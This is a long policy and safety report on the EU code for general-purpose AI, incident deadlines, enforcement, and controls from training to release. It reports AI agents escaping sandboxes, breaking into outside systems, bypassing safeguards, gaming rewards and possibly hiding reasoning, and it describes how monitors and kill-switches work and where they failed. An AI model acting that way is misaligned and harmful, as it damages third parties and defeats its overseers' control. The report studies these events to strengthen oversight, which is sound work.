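A new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if the company foresees no materially different risk scenario, the model scores no higher than its reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, and no known difference between the two would materially raise the risk. The company may disregard a small increase in ability that doesn't materially raise the risk. A small model could still qualify if it beat its reference model on one test, as Claude Haiku 5.5 beat Opus 5 at predicting RNA properties, but the company would have to justify treating it as similarly safe in the Model Report.

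The company makes the comparison separately for each risk. Suppose it builds a smaller version of its assistant in December. If engineers trained the small model further on code, it might qualify for biological risk but not for cyber risk. It would then need outside evaluators only for cyber risk. If it qualified for every risk, the company could also skip the six-monthly reports and the public summary.

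If the reference model later turns out not to be safe, the company has six months to find another reference or complete the work it skipped. That is a long time for a model already in use, though the company has to act sooner if it has reason to think the new model's risks are unacceptable.

This approach addresses Ziosi and colleagues' concern about companies reusing evidence without examining the differences between models. But it relies on lightweight benchmarks to detect those differences, which may miss a new ability that nobody has thought to test.

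### Who is responsible

Commitment 8 of the Code divides risk management into four responsibilities. A company is presumed to meet the main requirement if it assigns them roughly as follows.

| Responsibility | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Oversight of the whole process | A committee of the supervisory board, or an independent body |
| Ownership of the risks | Executives who run the work that creates them, such as the head of research |
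| Support and monitoring | Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, who doesn't run research or products |
| Assurance that the process works | A chief audit executive or similar, with support from internal audit and, where appropriate, outside reviewers |

Separating the second and third roles matters most when a deadline is close. The head of research may want to release the assistant on 16 August, while the chief risk officer has no product to launch and can challenge the assessment more freely. But the Code doesn't specify who has the final say if they disagree, and it allows companies to arrange the roles differently to suit their structure.

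The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) examines how to interpret these rules, focusing on the division of responsibilities, which it finds most in need of clarification. It analyses the rules' wording, context and purpose, compares them with practice in other safety-critical industries, and turns the results into priorities and a detailed checklist for companies.

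Companies must also give the responsible people enough staff, money, information and computing power. A safety team that has to compete with the training team for chips may not be able to finish its tests. The Code also calls for a healthy risk culture, which includes, for example, acting on internal warnings and not retaliating against staff who report systemic risks to the authorities.

### After release

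Monitoring continues until the company withdraws the model. Under the Code, the company might collect users' reports, pay people to find flaws or watch public forums for signs of misuse. It must also give enough outside evaluators free access to its most capable released version, including the model's chain of thought if available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Again, this access isn't required if the model is similar to a safe one. The company normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

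A change in the model's abilities, tools or use can require a new full assessment and an updated Model Report, as can a serious incident, a near miss or a better way of testing. October's retrained assistant is a clear case because the company has changed the model deliberately, and it must finish both the assessment and the report before release. Under the Code, a change in purely internal use, such as giving the coding agent more helper agents, requires only an update within a reasonable time.

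Deadlines for serious incidents are stricter. They run from the day the company learns that its model was directly or indirectly involved, and also apply when it has reasonable grounds to suspect this.

| Type of incident | Initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
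| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Suppose the company learns on 3 November that its coding agent has broken into another firm's systems. It must send a first report to the AI Office by 8 November, covering the harm, the events that led to it, the model's involvement and the company's response. It must then send intermediate reports at least every four weeks, with the first due by 6 December. If the company resolves the incident on 20 December, it has 60 days, until 18 February, to send a final report with a root cause analysis. It must keep the records for at least five years.

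The company can leave gaps in the first report if it says what it doesn't yet know. This is sensible, since working out how an agent escaped could take weeks. The short deadlines help only if someone notices the incident, though. The reporting period doesn't start until then, and a company that rarely checks its logs could miss an incident for months.

### Criticisms and replies

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. Meta can still comply with the Act by other means, so the Code arguably adds no duty for a company that rejects it. That option may be less useful in practice, because a company that chooses its own approach has to persuade the regulator that the approach is good enough.

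CSET judges that the chapter sets a minimum "far beyond current industry practices" and that this would improve safety if enough companies adopted it. Exceeding industry practice does not necessarily mean exceeding the law, since the Act may itself require more than companies were doing. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the third draft with what leading companies had already promised or done, which helps to identify the new demands.

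Safety researchers have mostly criticised weak verification and the risk of weak enforcement. In November 2026, three civil society groups, joined by researchers including Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check companies' claims, such as those about computing power and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Code partly addresses this with outside evaluators and samples of test results, and the AI Office can also evaluate models itself.

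It is less certain that the office has enough people to do this. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the office can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts and has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. A Commission official said the office intended to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with companies.

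### Enforcement up to December 2026

The rules for the Commission's model evaluations and fining procedures entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. One set of requests covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring, and the other covered copyright and training data.

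Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said the safety questions went to about ten companies with the most advanced models. In TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko*, she added that the Commission had sent guidance on conducting outside evaluations because the models had become so hard to assess.

The summer's incidents then became the first major test of the rules. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three organisations during tests. Both companies told the Commission before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. They also supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, as Constantin (2026) reports from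 Euronews in *AI must remain under human direction*.

In November, the Commission asked for more information. According to Uuk's summary, it asked how many incidents there had been, what effects they had in the EU and what each company had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor, a problem OpenAI had found in its own tests of Astra. It received the replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

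By early December, the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month or in January, according to Bloomberg's sources. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* also quotes a spokesperson who said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission could fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales if it found a breach.

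The AI Act exempts some research and development before a model reaches the market. Constantin reports that lawyers have argued this exemption puts testing beyond the Commission's reach. Bloomberg's sources countered that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The exemption would also be a weaker defence for a model that was already on sale when the company tested it.

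The Code explicitly covers development before release, but a voluntary code can't extend the law it is based on. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could enforce the invented company's duties only from the August release onwards, and the tests in spring, June and July would depend on the company keeping its promise to follow the Code.

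## Which controls belong to which phase

The incidents of 2026 suggest that models can do significant harm before release, which weakens the case for exempting research. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces most of the July break-in to a research model that the company never intended to release. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes Claude models that got into real computer systems during evaluations.

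### The incidents by phase

| When | Phase | What happened | What the developer did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| May and June | Training at OpenAI | Agents reached the internet and exchanged messages without permission | Rebuilt the affected system after an outage on 4 July, then resumed testing |
| July | Internal evaluation at OpenAI | Agents broke into Hugging Face, then into an OpenAI research cluster | Stopped the tests, paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest run until 28 August |
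| Reported 30 July | Evaluation of Claude models in an outside company's test environment | The models entered the systems of three organisations | Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, its riskier training environments |
| Reported 4 August | Evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute | Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet | Anthropic set stricter rules for outside evaluators |
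| 20 September | Training at OpenAI | A research model gained limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days |

None of these incidents began with a customer using a product. The two earliest were connected, because the model behind most of the July break-in was among those being trained in May and June. OpenAI found that this training had reinforced attempts to probe systems outside the task, which may have made the later behaviour more likely.

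Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. A team noticed an agent's messages and its internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the outage in July didn't know how significant these were. The agents regained access almost as soon as OpenAI had rebuilt the system. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced the break-in.

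The list is far from complete. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued the company, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

A released model reaches many more people than one in testing, including some who want to misuse it. But the same model can be more dangerous in a test than in a product, because developers often remove safeguards to measure its full ability. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. A standard whose controls begin at release would not cover tests run without those safeguards.

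### Filtering the data

The earliest control on the information a model learns is filtering the training data before pre-training. The developer uses keyword lists or automatic classifiers to remove documents on subjects such as weapons development, which reduces the amount of dangerous information a jailbreak could extract.

Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested data filtering in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training 6.9-billion-parameter models with and without documents about biological threats. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such material, more than ten times better than existing safeguards added after pre-training. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities, but the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt. The models were also small by frontier standards, and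 a larger one may be able to infer more of what was filtered out.

*Frontier Mitigations* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, raises another difficulty with filtering: much dangerous knowledge is also useful. Research on pathogens can help people develop vaccines as well as weapons. The problem is worse for cybersecurity, because repairing software takes much of the same knowledge as attacking it. Filtering would probably have done little to prevent the July break-in unless OpenAI had also given up much of its models' programming ability.

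A developer could instead distil a large model into specialised ones, such as a medical model that lacks the knowledge to develop weapons. The developer would then have to maintain many models, and the Forum says it is unclear how well this prevents people from restoring the missing abilities.

### Protecting the weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters or monitors, and the developer can't get the weights back. A training run produces usable weights long before it ends, so security has to be in place before pre-training starts.

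In a company-wide effort that began in April 2026, Anthropic reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused work on most new features. Teams could return to their old work only after meeting strict exit criteria, which most had met by early summer.

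Limits on outgoing traffic are useful partly because model weights are large. A thief could copy one terabyte of weights in about 17 minutes at a gigabyte per second, but would need more than 11 days at a megabyte per second. The delay helps only if someone is watching for slow, steady transfers.

The public evidence for weight security is weak. Anthropic lists its changes but reports no test of how well they would hold up against a capable attacker. Weight security also doesn't prevent harm by a model running where it should be. In the incidents of 30 July, the models did not have to escape from Anthropic's systems because an outside company had mistakenly left its test environment connected to the internet.

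A developer that controls a dangerous model's weights can stop using the model. After the July break-in, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the research model responsible for most of it.

### Reviewing training environments

A reinforcement-learning environment that rewards cheating can teach a model to cheat elsewhere. Anthropic's experience suggests that such environments are common. In February 2026, the company discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had begun to game its rewards, for instance by writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that didn't mention one. Anthropic went back to an earlier checkpoint and changed the environments.

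By spring, the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to them for about a month, rebuilt its review process, and flagged over 10% of the environments in use. The faults included rewards for cheating, broken tasks and configuration errors. An environment could return to use only after its owner fixed it and it passed the new review.

To see what such faults could lead to, Anthropic then trained a model on 80 of its own environments in which models could cheat, and tested it in simulations based partly on the summer's incidents. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox, attacked simulated outside companies and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training behaved far less badly, as did several of Anthropic's public models.

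This is good evidence that rewarding cheating can cause serious misbehaviour. It doesn't establish how much cheating is too much, because all 80 environments were faulty and a normal training mix contains far fewer faulty ones. The simulations may also be too easy. Anthropic's models entered real systems in tests, so good behaviour in these simulations doesn't guarantee good behaviour outside them.

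Some human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in use for longer. Suppose 100 environments are faulty, the automatic check finds 90 of them, and reviewers wrongly dismiss nine of those warnings. The developer then fixes 81 and continues to train on the other 19.

Anthropic also found that some training runs had accidentally used the model's chain of thought. This could teach a model to hide its reasoning, so a mistake during training could weaken the monitoring that developers rely on later.

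Test tasks need similar review. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, the evaluation behind the July break-in. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to confirm that a task is solvable before they run it. This is sensible, but it could exclude unsolved problems that would show what the strongest models can do.

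### Isolation and monitoring

Developers isolate a model by running it in a sandbox, a virtual computer with restricted connections. They also monitor it so someone can intervene if the sandbox fails. In July, OpenAI's monitors covered many training runs and most internal coding agents, but not the evaluations in which the break-in occurred. Anthropic had a similar gap, and for most evaluations it reviewed only a sample of the transcripts afterwards.

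According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token, and more powerful automated investigators examine anything suspicious. For Astra, the monitoring requirement extends to every use with tools.

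OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. An agent could therefore continue for about an hour after the problem is detected.

By November, the company had a faster method. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes a central service that must give permission before a research model can return an answer. A monitor can signal the service to refuse, which stops the model's output within 35 seconds. If the service fails, frontier research models can't produce output until it recovers. The new method removes the half-hour wait for a person but causes more false alarms that stop useful work.

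OpenAI estimates that its improved monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The estimate is probably optimistic because the company used what it learned from the incident to improve them. The September incident was a fairer test. Isolation failed again, but according to OpenAI the monitor caught the model contacting the chatbot. But one success isn't enough to tell how often a monitor misses something. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

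Anthropic's pauses served a similar purpose. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that they gave the company time to install live monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes. Anthropic's new classifier blocks an action before the model can carry it out, ends the task and alerts a person. During training, a model that loses reward when such a classifier catches it may learn to avoid detection, so the company built a modified version for its training environments.

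Outside evaluators now have to check that the sandbox is sealed before each evaluation and monitor the test as it runs. Anthropic also wants evaluators to write limits into their prompts as instructions, such as "do not access the internet", rather than as facts about the test. In the July incidents, Claude had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access, which may have led it to assume that the real systems it found were part of the simulation.

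OpenAI resumed training its most capable models on 1 October without internet access. It had previously kept a few connections for uses such as logging, but its own red-teaming agents found flaws in almost all of these services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Anthropic restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations in October after finding more cases of Claude bypassing safeguards. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that in one case, Claude submitted an online form against instructions. Anthropic's blocking tools stopped all the reported cases in later tests, but the company already knew what those cases looked like.

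Developers learn less about how a model behaves online if they train it only offline. Some tests need a live connection, and the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 one. A model trained only offline may first encounter real websites when staff begin to use it, so part of the risk moves to the next phase.

### Conditions for internal use

Employees who use a new model at work give it access it didn't have in training. At OpenAI, this can include the wider internet, Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, which summarizes the company's November policy. OpenAI therefore relies less on isolation in this phase and more on alignment, live monitoring and controls on where the model can send data. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company monitors all internal uses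 that involve tools.

OpenAI describes one test that could support a decision to allow internal use. The test begins just after an automatic reviewer blocks a model's action. The model passes if it stops or tries a safer alternative, and fails if it retries a similar command or tries to get around the reviewer. In this test, Astra never tried to get around the reviewer.

Such tests can't establish that a model has no serious fault. Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment as severe as the summer's incidents revealed. It has since added a test built on a faulty security exercise with no permitted solution, which should help it catch the same problem again but may not catch a different one. Behaviour can also change quickly between models. In internal use, OpenAI found that earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of a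 sandbox, while a newer one often kept looking for ways to act outside it.

A developer can partly allow for this by widening access gradually. The invented company, for example, could let its coding agent work on one project in June, with a person approving each change. It could add helper agents after a month in which the logs showed no problems, and keep the coding agent away from the assistant's training software until someone had tested the agent for that use. The developer would learn more about the agent at each step while limiting the damage it could do.

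### Releasing in stages

After release, the main new risk is misuse by strangers. A developer can start with a small group of users or restrict what most people can do, and OpenAI did both with Astra. OpenAI planned to let only a small group of testers use the model for advanced cybersecurity work, even after paying customers had it. Other defenders would get that access later through the Daybreak Blue programme.

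For everyone else, one barrier is Astra's refusal of dangerous requests, but 8.5% of those in OpenAI's jailbreak tests got past it, and attackers can keep trying. If attempts were independent and each had that chance of success, someone who made ten would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky and looks for abuse across several conversations, which can catch a persistent attacker.

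Early stages of a release are more likely to reveal accidents than deliberate misuse. Suppose one user in 10,000 would try to use a model for a serious cyberattack. A group of 1,000 ordinary users would have about a 10% chance of including such a person, and a smaller chance if the developer chose users it trusted. Seeing no misuse in the first week is therefore weak evidence that the safeguards against it are adequate.

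### Deployment corrections

If a danger becomes apparent only after release, the developer has to respond while people are using the model. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), by Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams, proposes a method for doing this, based on the idea of planned incident response from cybersecurity. It describes a range of measures short of shutting a model down.

| Correction | Example | Likely cost |
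|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Suspend an account, or admit only verified customers | Some honest users lose access |
| Limit frequency | Cap the number of requests per hour | Large customers have to wait |
| Limit capabilities | Remove a tool or filter more of the model's answers | The model becomes less useful |
| Limit uses | Forbid use in a high-risk setting | The developer has to detect violations |
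| Shut down | Withdraw the model for a time or permanently | Customers' products may stop working |

A graded response matters because a company whose only option is to shut a model down may hesitate until the harm is obvious. If ten accounts are misusing a model, the company can suspend them within minutes and investigate before doing anything that affects other users. The three researchers recommend that developers keep control over access to their models, set up teams to prepare these responses, and make sure customers accept in advance that corrections may happen.

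Developers now use several of these measures, and some are automated. If OpenAI's monitor detects signs that Astra is acting without authorisation, it pauses the task. In ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding product, the user may then have to review the action. For customers who connect their own software to the model, the task stops. OpenAI also has a team on call around the clock to respond to new jailbreaks.

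Developers can also withdraw an update. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) describes how the company returned ChatGPT users to an earlier version of GPT-4o in April 2025, days after an update, because the new version was too flattering. A full withdrawal would be much harder if hospitals or banks depended on the model, so a developer should have a safer replacement ready before it needs one.

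These corrections cannot undo harm that has already happened. A developer can suspend an attacker's account, but the attacker keeps whatever the model has written. Corrections also depend on someone detecting the problem, as do the EU's deadlines for reporting serious incidents.

### Open weights

O'Brien, Ee and Williams exclude open-weight models from their proposal because a developer can't enforce such restrictions on them. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own computer, remove its filters and train it to stop refusing requests. The developer can delete its own copy or publish a safer version, but it can't make anyone stop using the original.

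Publishing weights therefore needs a stricter decision gate than a release through the developer's own service. The developer has to consider how the model behaves today and also what other people could turn it into. OpenAI tried to find this out before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes training gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The resulting versions still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its High threshold in both areas.

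This is a much better test than checking whether the original model refuses dangerous requests, but it covers only the training methods and tools the testers had at the time. New scaffolding could make the same weights more capable a year later, when the developer could no longer do anything about it.

Data filtering is more valuable for open models than for closed ones because it affects the weights. *Deep Ignorance* found that the effects of filtering survived substantial adversarial fine-tuning. Unlearning also changes the weights, but further training can often reverse it.

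Publishing weights lets researchers study the model directly and means users don't depend on one company's prices or decisions. A developer can preserve some of these benefits at lower risk by offering the model through its own service first and publishing the weights months later, once it knows more about how people use and misuse the model. Waiting also gives defenders time to fix software flaws that the model can find. They may not have long, because OpenAI expects open models to soon reach capabilities comparable to those behind the July incident.

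### Whether early controls cost less

Supporters of shifting left often argue that faults cost less to fix early, and can cite figures from software. In *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (2001), Barry Boehm and Victor Basili wrote that fixing a problem after delivery often costs 100 times as much as fixing it during requirements and design. For small, non-critical systems, they put the ratio closer to five to one.

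A later study, *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies et al., 2017), examined 171 projects from 2006 to 2014 and found no consistent or substantial increase in the effort needed to resolve problems left until later phases. The teams used a disciplined development process, so the result may not apply to chaotic projects. Still, a standard for AI can't assume that fixing problems early reduces the effort a hundredfold.

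The size of the difference matters because developers have to pay for a precaution on every project, including those that would never have needed it. A fully effective precaution saves money when p × r is greater than 1, where p is the share of projects that would otherwise need a late fix and r is the ratio of the fix's cost to the precaution's. At a ratio of 100, the precaution is worthwhile if more than 1% of projects would need the fix, while at a ratio of five the threshold is 20%.

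The 2026 incidents offer some evidence for acting early in frontier AI development. Anthropic lost three days of training in February when it caught cheating during a run. OpenAI didn't follow up the signs it saw in late May, and after July it lost two weeks of some training and held back its largest run for longer. The comparison is limited because these were different faults at different companies. Warnings are also easier to recognise in hindsight, and OpenAI's staff may have had many others to deal with in May.

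The main objection to relying on early controls is that developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that evaluations first suggested Astra might be Critical only a few days before 7 August. In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum found that developers relied more on controls after deployment than on limiting what a model can learn, because they could implement and assess the later controls more reliably.

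This objection applies mainly to controls aimed at a particular ability, such as a filter for cyberattack requests. A developer can't design one well until it knows what the model can do, but it can protect weights, review training environments, isolate models and prepare a way to stop them without knowing this. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* accordingly calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

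The cost comparison also assumes that a late fix is possible. Once a developer has published a model's weights or a thief has copied them, the developer cannot get them back at any cost, so the case for protecting weights early holds even if ordinary software faults cost the same to fix at any stage.

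## How safety cases and audits show that the work was done

A developer that has protected its weights, reviewed its training environments and isolated its models still has to convince other people that it did this work and that the work made the models safe. The two claims need different evidence. Process evidence is a record that someone carried out a task, such as a signed review of a training environment. Outcome evidence is a record of the result, such as logs showing that no agent in a training run contacted an outside computer.

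Process evidence and outcome evidence can each mislead alone. Anthropic's reviewers examined warnings about faulty environments and dismissed some that were correct, so complete review records would have included environments that still rewarded cheating. A good test result can mislead if the test problems leaked into the training data or the model recognised the test. Outcome evidence about rare failures also takes a very long time to collect, which is why IEC 61508 relies heavily on process. A developer therefore needs both kinds of evidence and an explanation of how they fit together.

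### What four documents can establish

| Document | What a reader can learn from it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist | Which tasks the developer says it has done | Whether it did them well, and whether the list includes the right tasks |
| System card, published with a model | The test results and safeguards the developer chose to report | What the developer didn't test, and how it made its decisions |
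| Safety case | Why the developer thinks its evidence adds up to acceptable safety in a stated setting | Whether the evidence is accurate and the reasoning complete |
| Audit | Which claims an outsider could confirm | Anything outside the auditor's scope or access |

The OECD's Hiroshima reporting framework works much like a checklist. The OECD built it at the G7's request so that organisations could report how they apply an international code of conduct for advanced AI. *Inside AI risk management* (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, 2026) counts 31 reports from June to September 2026, compared with 25 in 2025. The current form covers seven themes, including risk evaluation, information security and incident management. Several questions combine tick boxes with written descriptions, so readers can count how many organisations report a practice and see how they apply it.

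These reports are weak evidence of what frontier developers do. Participation is voluntary, so careful organisations may be more likely to take part. The OECD also simplified the form, partly to attract smaller companies. Even if all 31 organisations ticked a box for testing before release, these would only be claims about process, with no evidence that the tests could detect a dangerous model. The OECD plans a fuller analysis of the reports it receives by 15 January 2027.

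A system card contains more outcome evidence, but usually about a finished model. A list of the model's test scores would not reveal employees' warnings about how the tests were run, or how executives responded. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, which carries New York Times reporting, describes emails that two OpenAI employees sent to executives months before the Hugging Face break-in. They warned that the company wasn't monitoring new models properly during tests. According to the employees, executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so the models could launch on time, and added no security measures. OpenAI says it takes such concerns seriously.

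David Robinson, the lead writer of GPT-6 Astra's system card, has since resigned from OpenAI. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he said AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough" and that the problem lies in their culture as well as in rules and laws.

### A safety case for continuing a training run

A safety case consists of a claim, an argument for it, and evidence that supports the argument. It also states its assumptions, and someone has to challenge the case. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues, and industries from aviation to healthcare later adopted them. AMLAS provides patterns for writing safety cases for machine learning.

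Suppose the invented company is halfway through a reinforcement learning run for its coding agent. It wants to continue for two more weeks, during which the agent will make a million attempts at tasks.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Over the two weeks, the expected number of unnoticed break-outs from the sandbox is at most 0.05 |
| Argument | The agent seldom tries to get out, the sandbox stops nearly every try, and the monitor catches most of the rest |
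| Evidence | The agent tried to get out in 12 of 10,000 recent attempts; a red team tried 3,000 times and never succeeded; the monitor caught 291 of 300 staged break-outs |
| Assumptions | The red team is as skilled as the agent; the agent doesn't change much in two weeks; the sandbox and monitor fail independently |
| Challenge | An engineer from another team looks for faults in the case |

At the current rate, a million attempts would include about 1,200 tries at breaking out. By the 3/n rule, the red team's result supports a success rate below 0.1%, so up to 1.2 of these tries would succeed. The monitor missed 3% of the staged break-outs, so about 0.036 successful break-outs would go unnoticed. The claim appears to hold.

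The engineer objects that an agent that can break out of the sandbox may also be able to evade the monitor. If the monitor missed half of the break-outs, the expected number would be 0.6, or 12 times the limit. The company responds with more testing. After 60,000 red-team attempts with no successes, the upper bound on the success rate is 0.005%, and the expected number falls to 0.03 even if the monitor misses half of the break-outs.

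The engineer also doubts that the agent will stay the same for two weeks, since the run is meant to change it. The company therefore approves only one week and will then repeat the tests on the new version. The approval lapses sooner if the agent's rate of attempted break-outs doubles or someone changes the sandbox.

This case still has gaps. The figure of one half is a guess, and the calculation ignores any harm the agent does before the monitor's alert stops it. But a reviewer can at least see which figures came from tests and which from judgement, and dispute each separately.

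Real safety cases take a lot of work. In 2025, Anthropic produced a pilot report on whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the company's work or its safeguards. Bowman (2025) reports in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the analysis took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people and filled 60 pages. It examined nine representative paths to catastrophic harm. The usual arguments, which rest on a model's limited capability, its alignment or the controls around it, proved inadequate for current models. A company deciding whether to continue a training run can't wait six months, so it would have to write a much shorter case or reuse large parts of an earlier one.

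### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

In August 2026, OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company wanted to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding," but it did not say publicly how much evidence would be enough.

On 28 September, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a full safety case. OpenAI calls this a "north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of AI capability brings unexpected complexity.

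The documentation would cover alignment, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* describes many of the measures:

- People and AI agents review the training data, and graders penalise attempts to exploit the environment. Automated graders don't see the model's chain of thought.
- The developer tracks how often models recognise tests and sets thresholds that block further work.
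- Red teams use versions of the model from the training run to attack the sandbox and every service the model could touch. The developer keeps transcripts in storage that nobody can alter.
- A live monitor sends urgent alerts to someone on call and can pause the run automatically.

卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes how approval would work. Another team member looks for weaknesses in the case and writes a dissent report, which includes a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must respond. Senior leaders then review the case, including the head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. This is a much stronger decision gate than CRISP-DM's.

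Auditors and internal oversight bodies, such as the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, would get enough access to check the safety case. If someone discovered a new security flaw that might invalidate the case, the company would follow a prepared plan to pause all affected runs. The leaders responsible for a run would be accountable for its safety case in their performance reviews. After a serious incident, OpenAI would investigate how training had produced the model's behaviour and publish its findings.

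OpenAI is still writing a framework to codify the proposal, and the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. They also appear not to specify how much residual risk should stop a run, so each leader with a veto could apply a different limit. These leaders all work for OpenAI, whose launch dates depend on the runs they would be stopping.

thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would add the board and members of the technical staff to those with a veto. He also wants an attempt at misbehaviour to count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. Under that rule, the 12 attempted break-outs in the example would each be an incident for the company to handle, whereas the safety case uses them only to calculate a rate.

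By November, OpenAI had put part of the proposal into practice. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that its researchers must link every job in which a model acts as an agent to an approved safety case. The link makes it easy to check that an approved case exists, but not that the case is sound. On 30 November, OpenAI suggested that the whole industry demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (Anews, 2026) reports that the first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

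### Whether safety cases start too late

Feakins and colleagues want one safety case to follow a model through its whole life. They argue that the usual focus on release undermines the reason for using safety cases. Researchers justify the method by its long use in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, which build the case from the start of design. AI developers can't appeal to that record if they use the name without the techniques.

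Clymer and colleagues build their influential framework around a "deployment window" and say only that others could adapt it to decisions about training. Feakins and colleagues also criticise a published example for citing evidence that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack without an argument connecting the evidence to that claim. A low score on a hacking test, for instance, supports the claim only if the test covers the relevant attacks and the testers drew out the model's full ability.

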